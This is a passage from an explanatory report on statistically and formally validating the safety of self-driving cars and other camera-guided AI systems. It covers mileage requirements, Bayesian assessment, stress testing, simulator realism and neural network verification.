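The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. To show that cars with some fatal crashes are nonetheless safer than people, a developer has to compare two rates. Kalra and Paddock give the number of miles as

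$$n = \lambda_A\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\lambda_H - \lambda_A}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_H$ is the human death rate per mile and $\lambda_A$ is the car's. The constant $z_\alpha = 1.645$ limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%. The constant $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives a car that really is safer an 80% chance of passing.

If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, showing this takes about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the fleet of 100. If it is 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. The mileage rises steeply because the calculation divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Dropping the requirement for an 80% chance of passing cuts the 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but a car that is 20% safer then has only a 50% chance of passing.

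Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure:

| What the test would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
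| Rate lower than the human one, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A developer could drive enough miles to measure the crash rate, but a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate. A car might avoid nearly all car-park scrapes and still fail to see a stationary lorry on a motorway. The human figures are also uncertain, because people don't report every injury and crash. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that the true numbers are nearer 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A test fleet that records every bump would therefore look worse than it is when compared with the reported figures. Human driving has also been getting safer. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car that only matched that rate would have been much less safe than human drivers in 2013.

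A larger fleet would finish the test sooner but would still have to drive the same number of miles. With 2,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take under eight months. Robotaxi companies now run fleets much larger than 100 cars, but they drive most of their miles with passengers on board, after they have already made the decision to carry passengers that the test was supposed to inform.

### One failure in a billion hours

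Aviation sets a much stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known version, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

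The rule of three gives 3 billion failure-free hours for this target. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need about 340 years.

The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion from a slightly different requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They then considered two ways to avoid such long tests.

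One approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Programmers test a program, fix each bug as they find it, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But late bugs cause failures very rarely, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

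The other is redundancy, in which three separately written programs vote. Moderate testing of each program would be enough if they failed independently, but programs can share weaknesses, just as sensors can. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing can't rule out joint failures at the rates that matter. Suppose that each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and that both fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if they failed independently, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failures.

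Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of belief. For an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, they derive the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours:

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Showing an even chance of a billion hours without failure would first take a billion hours of failure-free testing. "Knowing nothing" can be expressed mathematically in several ways, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that choosing a different one can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. The only alternative to such long testing is to start with a strong belief that the system is safe, and that belief needs a scientific basis.

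They doubted that developers could supply one. A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target.

One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British nuclear guideline under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protection has to provide the rest of the safety. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible. For learned perception, the difficulty is finding protection that does not depend on the same view of the scene.

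### Giving credit for design evidence

None of these calculations includes evidence of careful design. A car with a well-verified emergency braking system needs as many failure-free miles as one whose engineers did no analysis. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) proposed including such evidence through a method they call conservative Bayesian inference.

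Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When the test contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete curve over failure rates as small as one in a billion. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only two facts about the unknown rate $X$:

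$$P(X \le \epsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X \ge p_l) = 1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the engineering goal, $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets it, and $p_l$ is a floor that no car can get below, since tyres burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these two facts, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim.

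For a test with no deaths and a claim that the rate is at most $p$, with $p$ above $\epsilon$, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $\epsilon$, because that is the worst a car meeting the goal can be. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ at a rate just above $p$, since a car that only just breaks the claim is the hardest unsafe car to catch. Nothing lies between the two, because any probability there would count in favour of the claim. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence in the claim is at least

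$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the claim $p$ and set the goal $\epsilon$ a hundred times lower. With $\theta = 0.9$, supporting the claim with 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the RAND study.

Odds make it easier to see why less testing is needed. A prior confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car, and the required 95% is 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. A car at the goal would complete 69 million miles without a death 99% of the time, and a car at the human rate would do so 47% of the time. That result is about twice as likely for the car at the goal, which is just enough to raise the odds to the required level, though the test by itself would hardly separate a very safe car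 from an ordinary one.

Solving the formula for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right),$$

and the answer changes quickly with $\theta$:

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
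| 95% | 0 |

At 50%, nearly all of the saving is gone, and at 10% the method takes far more miles than the RAND calculation. At 95%, the car needs no road test because the assessor already has the required confidence. The saving therefore depends almost entirely on whether the assessor can defend the figure in the left-hand column.

That confidence is hard to justify, because it means being 90% sure, before the car has driven on public roads, that the car will kill someone less often than about once in 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't rely on machine learning, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods and compare it with similar systems long in use. But the confidence has to apply to the whole car, including the perception that triggers the subsystem.

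A track record does not help much either. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, eight earlier projects that all met the goal would justify 90% confidence that the ninth would too. But confirming by road testing alone that one of them had met the goal would take about 27 billion death-free miles.

The method also requires many more miles after a death. For a stricter claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, again with 90% prior confidence, the formula gives about 186 million miles if nobody dies. With one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.9 billion. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely gives 1.15 billion miles after one death. The 3.9 billion figure is so high because the assessor has said only that a good car's rate lies between the floor and the goal. The worst case then places good cars at the floor of one death per million billion miles. A death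 is almost impossible at that rate, so one death counts heavily against the car being good. An assessor who could justify a higher floor would need fewer miles.

Clean driving, no matter how much, also can't support a claim stricter than the goal $\epsilon$. The two starting facts are consistent with both a car that just meets the goal and one that easily beats it, and the method assumes the worse case.

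### When test miles stop counting

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the system and its surroundings stay the same. In practice, developers change the software every few weeks or months and expand into new places.

A software update can undo the value of earlier testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, so high confidence in the fixed program requires high confidence that the fix introduced no new fault. In conventional software, engineers can sometimes argue that a change affects only one isolated part. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to any image, including those it used to get right, so this argument is much harder to make. The safety of the latest version is what matters, and that version may be an exception to an overall trend of improvement.

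Discarding all the old miles after every update would also be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to carry over some of the evidence. The assessor states a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If the old version has just completed its 69 million clean miles, the new version needs no further testing when $\phi$ is 100%, another 19 million clean miles when it is 99%, and about 170 million when it is 80%.

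The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the old version began with 90% confidence that it was a hundred times safer than people. The new version has only an 80% chance of being as safe as the old one, and the method assumes the worst about the other 20%. A developer with strong direct evidence about the new version might do better to assess it from scratch.

The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city, with $\phi$ as the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. Testing in dry weather on wide streets may give little support for a high $\phi$ in a place with snow and trams. A very long and very good record in the old city can even increase the number of new miles required, because it starts to favour the possibility that the car is exceptionally safe there but not in the new city.

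Independence is a particular problem for perception, because cameras produce so many similar images. Suppose that a car passes 100 pedestrians, films each for ten seconds at 30 frames per second, and detects them in every frame. The pedestrian, the coat and the background hardly change within ten seconds, so most of the 30,000 frames repeat the same test. Counting every frame as an independent trial would bound the miss rate at 0.01% per frame, whereas counting each pedestrian as one trial bounds the failure rate at 3% per encounter.

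Survey statisticians have a standard correction for groups of similar observations. If each group has $m$ observations with correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ observations are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.9, the 30,000 frames are worth about 111. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 970. A test without misses gives no way to estimate how strongly misses are correlated, so the safer choice is to count encounters. Miles can be dependent too, for example when a fleet drives the same few routes every day. Zhao and colleagues treat miles as independent and leave the effect of correlation to future work.

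Many developers have reported disengagements, in which the human safety driver takes over from the automated system. Unlike deaths, these happen often enough to show a trend, which has generally been downward. Zhao and colleagues argue against using this trend to judge safety, although they find it useful for planning further tests.

The number of times a safety driver takes over depends on the driver as well as the car, and the driver will be absent once the car operates by itself. Drivers may take over because the car is braking uncomfortably or an unfamiliar junction makes them nervous, when nothing dangerous would have happened. They may also fail to notice real danger that passes without consequences. As the car gets better, drivers trust it more and pay less attention, so the number of takeovers can fall partly because they have stopped catching its mistakes. A company can also lower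 the number by telling its drivers to intervene less.

Developers can also run far more trials in simulation and use rare-event methods to concentrate those trials on dangerous cases, but the results still depend on how well the simulator matches real driving conditions.

### Where errors are common enough to count

In medical imaging, researchers can use a trial to count the errors that matter. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

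The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers that the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

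Before the trial, the researchers decided to treat AI support as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI support narrowly met this criterion. The trial did not show a reduction in interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

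It did show that screening found a larger share of the cancers with AI support. Sensitivity (the same ratio as recall) was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, while 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a clear result in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

The researchers could measure all this because about one woman in 600 developed an interval cancer, and two years of follow-up identified those women. If a car with the death rate of human drivers drove one mile for each woman in the trial, we would expect about 0.001 deaths. The mammography trial also had no closed loop, since a radiologist's decision about one image does not change the next woman's image.

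Even this trial has limits that a car developer would recognize. It tested AI together with radiologists, so it did not show how safe the AI would be alone. Recruitment ended in December 2022 and the main result appeared in January 2026, so the software could have changed in between. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England is now starting a much larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years.

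Kalra and Paddock mention that regulators could apply the "no worse than" standard to cars too, and that this might take fewer miles than proving the cars safer than human drivers. Suppose a regulator used the Swedish margin and accepted any car whose death rate was at most 20% above that of human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car that was in fact 20% safer than human drivers would still need about 2.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing.

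## What does a deliberate search for failures add?

Most trials of a good system produce no failures, so it takes many trials to bound a rare failure rate. A tester with a simulator can choose the trials instead of drawing them at random. Falsification, a deliberate search for conditions in which the system fails, can uncover in hours a failure that might take years to appear in service, but it does not measure how often that failure would occur.

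*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Three of its authors also co-wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), which puts such methods into one mathematical framework.

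### Searching for a way to fail

If testers record only whether each run passed or failed, ten passes don't help them choose what to try next. They therefore score each run by its robustness, which Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains is a measure of how close the run came to violating the requirement. For a taxiing aircraft, robustness could be the smallest distance to the edge of the taxiway. An optimisation procedure then changes the conditions a little at a time and keeps the changes that reduce this distance.

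The tester also has to decide which conditions to vary. Changing camera pixels one by one mostly produces meaningless noise, so many searches vary a description of the scene and let a simulator draw the image. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes one such search. Boeing gave researchers at Berkeley a network called TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera on the wing. Boeing did not describe the training images, so the researchers did not know in advance where the gaps in the training data might be. They searched over six scene parameters, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation. When a search like this finds a failure, engineers can add similar scenes to the training set.

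### Adaptive stress testing

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for the most likely failure of a similar taxiing system. Adaptive stress testing treats the simulator as a Markov decision process in which the environment makes the decisions and tries to make the aircraft fail. The state $s$ is the state of the simulator, and the action $a$ is a disturbance, here a change to the camera image. The search runs as follows:

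1. Load a starting state.
2. Choose a disturbance and advance the simulator by one step.
3. Check whether the system has failed or the run has ended.
4. Record a reward, and use the rewards so far to choose better disturbances next time.

The search needs only these functions from the simulator, so it works without access to the simulator's code. The reward is

$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the system has failed,}\\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run continues,}\\ -\alpha-\beta\,\mathrm{dist}(s) & \text{if the run ends without a failure.}\end{cases}$$

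Here $p(a)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance and $\mathrm{dist}(s)$ is how far the system was from failing. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are very large, so the search first learns to cause a failure. After that, it can improve its total only by using likelier disturbances. Logarithms turn products into sums, so two independent disturbances with a chance of 1 in 10 each together carry the same penalty as one with a chance of 1 in 100. The formula does not account for how bad a failure is, so a tester who cares about severity has to include it in the definition of failure, for example by counting only collisions above a certain speed.

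In the experiment, a simulated Cessna taxied at 5 metres per second and took one image per second. The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a small network turned it into a rudder command. Even 128 pixel values are too many to search at every step, so Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network's output. For a given limit $\delta$ on the change to each pixel, Marabou found the pattern that pushed the rudder command furthest to one side. The search then only had to choose the size and direction of the disturbance. The researchers treated smaller changes as more likely, using a bell curve they chose.

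In 400 random runs before the search, under four kinds of cloud cover, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. By the rule of three, 400 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.75% in those conditions.

The search then found pixel changes of 0.028, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that sent the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline. With changes of 0.040, pushing the rudder command in the same direction each time was enough to do this. That failed at 0.035, but the search found a less obvious method, which was to turn the aircraft right first and then sharply left off the taxiway.

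The failures had a cause that engineers could address. The network was most vulnerable to the disturbances where the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the same disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway if it crossed in a gap but stayed on the taxiway if it crossed on a dash. The random runs had not revealed this weakness.

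It is harder to say how much the weakness matters in practice. Marabou picked the worst pattern for every image, and nothing suggests that puddles or skid marks would produce the worst pattern for 26 images in a row, as the failure at 0.028 required. Whether a failure counts as "likely" also depends on the researchers' bell curve. Their scores rank an 11-image failure at 0.040 above the 26-image failure at 0.028, but the scores come from probability densities, which depend on the units. Measuring pixel changes on a scale of 0 to 1 instead of in standard deviations would reverse the ranking.

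### From a failure to a failure rate

To estimate a failure rate, let $x$ stand for everything that varies in one run, such as weather, traffic and disturbances, and let $p(x)$ be its probability in real use. Set $f(x)=1$ if the run fails and $f(x)=0$ if it does not. Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws $n$ runs from $p$ and takes the share that fail:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i).$$

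Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call estimating a failure rate from random simulations inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. If the true rate is $\mu$, the standard error after $n$ simulations is about $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$ as a fraction of $\mu$. Reducing this error to 10% takes $n\mu = 100$, or about 100 observed failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that means 100 million simulations. A 95% margin of error of 10% takes nearly four times as many.

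Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing runs from a different distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and correcting for the change:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a car fails only when low sun shines into the camera. This happens in one run in 1,000, and the car fails in one in 1,000 of those runs, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes low sun appear in half of the simulations, 500 times as often as in reality, and corrects for this by counting each failure as 1/500 of a failure. Getting the 100 failures needed then takes about 200,000 runs instead of 100 million.

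The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails in ordinary light once in a million runs, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then about two in a million. Only 100,000 of the tester's runs have ordinary light, so there is a 90% chance that none of them fails. In that case, the tester would report a rate of one in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. If one of those runs did fail, its large weight would push the estimate up to about 11 in a million.

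Testers therefore usually search for failures first and estimate their probability afterwards. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a Norwegian certification company, describes finding the likely failure region, concentrating the tests there, and then certifying the resulting probability statistically. The search can use a stand-in that takes less compute than the simulator. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a predictive model on logs of the system's earlier runs, uses it to score possible tests, and runs only the most promising ones in the simulator.

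The estimate also depends on $p$, the distribution of conditions in real use. If low sun is ten times as common as the tester assumed, the failures it causes are ten times as common as estimated, and more simulations will not correct the error.

### What a search without failures covers

Julian and colleagues found no failure when they limited pixel changes to 0.027, but that doesn't prove there is none. At 0.035, where the guided search found a failure, they also tried picking the worst of 5,000 random patterns for each image, which took about as long as running Marabou. With those patterns, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline, so a tester who used only random patterns would have missed the failure.

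Coverage measures how thoroughly tests have explored the possible conditions. Dang (2018) writes in *Semi-formal Validation of CPS* that coverage lets a tester quantify correctness when tests find no bug. For road vehicles, testers usually define coverage in terms of scenarios. A scenario describes the road, the weather and how other road users behave over time. Testers write scenarios by hand, generate them by varying parameters, or reconstruct them from recorded drives and crash reports. Some testers start from triggering events, which are conditions, such as a poor-quality reflection, that can make a sensor system behave dangerously. Hoss and colleagues note that engineers can use these events as perception tests once they have identified them.

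One way to measure coverage is to divide the design domain into situations and count those with tests. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night, which gives eight situations. Ten conditions with five values each would give nearly 10 million. A few dozen tests are enough to include every pair of values, such as fog together with a cyclist, so a developer could claim full coverage of pairs after testing almost none of the combinations.

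Testing may provide little evidence about some of the situations it covers. Suppose a detector passes all of 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary driving, and 1% of them take place on windy, rainy nights. With 95% confidence, the overall failure rate is below 0.03%, but the 100 tests on windy, rainy nights only show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate in those conditions is below 3%. Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate and its uncertainty for each situation, then weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. This shows where the evidence is thin, which can't be seen from a single average.

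Their method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. That assumption can be wrong, as with the taxiing aircraft, whose failures depended on whether it crossed the centreline at a dash or a gap. Few engineers would have listed that condition alongside rain and time of day. A coverage score measures only the listed conditions, so it can be perfect even when the list omits a dangerous one.

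### Recorded images and closed loops

A developer can test perception on recorded sensor data or in a closed loop. Recorded images are real, and engineers can run several detectors on the same ones. But the vehicle's actions don't change the recording. If a network steers slightly too far left, the next recorded image still comes from the middle of the lane. In a closed loop, the car would drift and the camera would capture the road from an angle that may not appear in any recording.

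The two kinds of test can rank systems differently. Smyers and colleagues compared two aircraft detectors, and the one with higher recall on a fixed set of images had more near-collisions in the closed-loop test. Both tests used rendered images from a flight simulator, so the reversal didn't come from a difference between real and artificial images. Similarly, in robotics, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a control network with lower error on held-out data does not necessarily succeed more often on a real robot.

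Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators, where unrealistic images are again a problem. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the effect of this problem with a small real car and a simulated copy of it. They tested whether two driving systems could each stay in their lane and avoid obstacles. One was a neural network, trained on real camera images, that steered directly from the camera. The other used lidar to find obstacles and conventional software to plan a path around them. Besides testing in pure simulation and in reality, the researchers ran two intermediate tests. The real car drove using simulated sensor data in the first, and using real sensor data with virtual objects inserted in the second.

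| Test | Camera network, hard track | Lidar system, hard track | Camera network, new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 5 of 5 runs failed | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | not tested |
| Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Real car, real sensor data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

On the hard track, simulation ranked the two systems in the wrong order. A developer who relied on it would have rejected the camera network, which never failed on the real track, and chosen the lidar system, which failed half the time. In the new room, simulation instead overestimated the camera network, which passed all three simulated runs. The network's very small error on its training recordings gave no sign of the problem either.

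The intermediate tests help to locate the cause. When the camera network controlled the real car but still received simulated images, the results did not change, so the cause was the images and not the car's simulated motion. When the researchers bypassed the lidar system's perception and gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the planner completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The simulator had reproduced the driving well enough but had made perception too easy.

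These results come from a small number of indoor runs with a toy-sized car. Chance is unlikely to explain five failures against none, but it would produce a split at least as uneven as four in eight against none in eight about 8% of the time. The exact match between real runs and runs with virtual objects might not hold in a larger experiment or on a public road.

Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported the same weakness, saying that shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to simulate. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning may therefore be unsuitable for testing perception.

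### How well researchers have measured the gap

A simulator that is too easy creates false confidence, and one that is too hard creates false alarms, which send engineers after faults that the real system does not have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms in a survey of 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, such as the similarity of simulated and real images or a detector's scores on each. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. The survey therefore contains much more evidence about whether simulated images resemble real ones than about whether a car that crashes in simulation would also crash on the road.

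Some researchers avoid the question by designing tests for a narrower claim. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar driving scenario with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so any drop in performance must come from the change. The comparison can show that a driving system depends on familiar scenes. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads.

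### Simulators that are themselves learned

Developers increasingly use learned world models, which are neural networks that predict what the sensors will record next from what they record now and what the vehicle does. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) uses one to generate camera and lidar data for situations such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. These models can produce scenes that would take engineers a long time to build by hand. But because the world model is also learned, the tester has to consider its errors as well as those of the system under test.

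Most world models learn from recordings of ordinary driving, in which people rarely do anything reckless. A driving system under test may swerve in a way that no recorded driver did, and the model then has to extrapolate what would happen next. *Physical AI* describes a related bias in robotics, where models trained on demonstrations tend to predict that actions succeed because the demonstrations include few failures. This bias is especially serious in a safety test because it can make an unsafe system look safe.

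Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for deciding how far to trust such a model:

- **L0:** The generated video looks plausible.
- **L1:** Different actions lead to correspondingly different results.
- **L2:** The developer has declared the conditions and the length of simulation for which the model is valid, and the model rejects anything outside them.
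- **L3:** Testers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the system under test.
- **L4:** Simulated results correlate with real ones within the declared conditions.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better-looking video was worse at following the commanded actions. Visual quality was therefore a poor guide to which model would make the better test. The levels are a proposal, and the researchers say nobody has yet tested whether they are sufficient or in the right order.

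Evidence on L4 comes mostly from robot arms, where real trials are cheap and failures do little harm. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a controller for opening and closing drawers, saved at successive stages of training. Their success rates were 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4% in the world model, and 0%, 63.0%, 79.7% and 87.1% in separate physical trials. The ranking was the same in both, but the world model showed some successes for a version that never succeeded in the physical trials, and the best version failed in 30.6% of simulated runs, more than double its physical failure rate of 12.9%.

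Other results show closer agreement. Runway, which builds world models, reports in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real scores for eight robot controllers. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator, not with real robots. One world model ranked eight controllers in the same order as the simulator, and its scores differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. A second scored the three best controllers 12 to 18 points too low.

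This accuracy is useful for choosing between controllers that succeed 30% and 85% of the time. It is far from enough to support a safety claim about rare failures, because an error of 2.8 percentage points is 28,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in a million. A world model can also predict success rates accurately but get the causes of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that those that predicted the right outcomes did not always reproduce how the controller failed, so an engineer who used them to look for a fault might repair the wrong thing.

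A tester can also steer a world model toward failures. *StressDream* (2026) guides generated video toward a failure described in words, because ordinary generation may miss such events. This is falsification with a learned simulator, and it can suggest dangers worth checking. Other tests are still needed to establish whether the generated failure could really happen, and how often.

### Checking a simulator against reality

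Waabi, a self-driving truck company, argues that the most direct way to check a simulator is to drive identical scenarios in simulation and in reality and compare what the vehicle does. Comparing overall statistics, such as average speed or how often the vehicle brakes hard, is a weaker check because errors in different scenarios can cancel out. For example, a simulator that is too easy in rain and too hard in sunshine could still produce the right overall statistics.

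Paired runs are expensive, however, and it takes a great many of them to show that a failure is rare. Suppose that a car fails in one simulated run in a million, but that one in 1,000 of the runs it passes in simulation would fail on a real road. The real failure rate is then about 1,000 times the simulated one. To show with 95% confidence that such hidden failures occur in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about 3 million randomly chosen real runs without a hidden failure, as many as it would take to test the car without a simulator.

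Developers can do better by choosing the real runs deliberately. If the search has found that low sun causes failures, they can drive into low sun on a closed track and see whether the same failures appear. A few dozen runs may be enough to confirm or reject a simulated failure. These runs provide much less evidence about scenarios that are safe in simulation but not in reality, because the search gives developers no reason to test them.

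## Can mathematics guarantee what a camera-guided system will do?

A search can miss failures, so neural network verification tries to prove that none exist. After training, a network is a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, so a program can calculate limits on its output for a whole set of inputs at once. The proof's usefulness depends on how well that set is described, which is the difficult part for cameras.

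### Proving that small changes don't matter

The property that researchers most often prove about image networks is local robustness. Take an image $x_0$ whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a small number $\epsilon$. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network picks for image $x$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if no change of at most $\epsilon$ to each pixel alters its answer:

$$|x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) = f(x_0).$$

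In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) trace interest in this property to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that even the most accurate networks can change their answer after pixel changes too small for people to notice.

Testing can't establish local robustness. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are $3^{3072}$ images to try, a number with 1,466 digits.

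Bound propagation tracks ranges of values instead. Suppose a toy network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$. Its output $y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$ is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the answer is right as long as $y$ is positive. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at least $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. This bound is valid but too loose to prove that the answer is always right, because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which can't happen.

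Branching removes the slack by splitting the range at $x = 0$. If $x$ is zero or more, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at least 0.5. If $x$ is zero or less, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again at least 0.5. Both halves are safe, so the whole range is safe.

Verifiers can also track how each unit depends on the input. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These limits add up to 1 for every such $x$, which gives $y \ge 0.5$ without branching. In a large network, even linear bounds like these are too loose to prove everything, so the best verifiers calculate them first and then branch on the cases they leave unproven. Branching on a hidden unit can double the number of cases, so branching on 40 units can produce a trillion.

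### What verifiers can handle now

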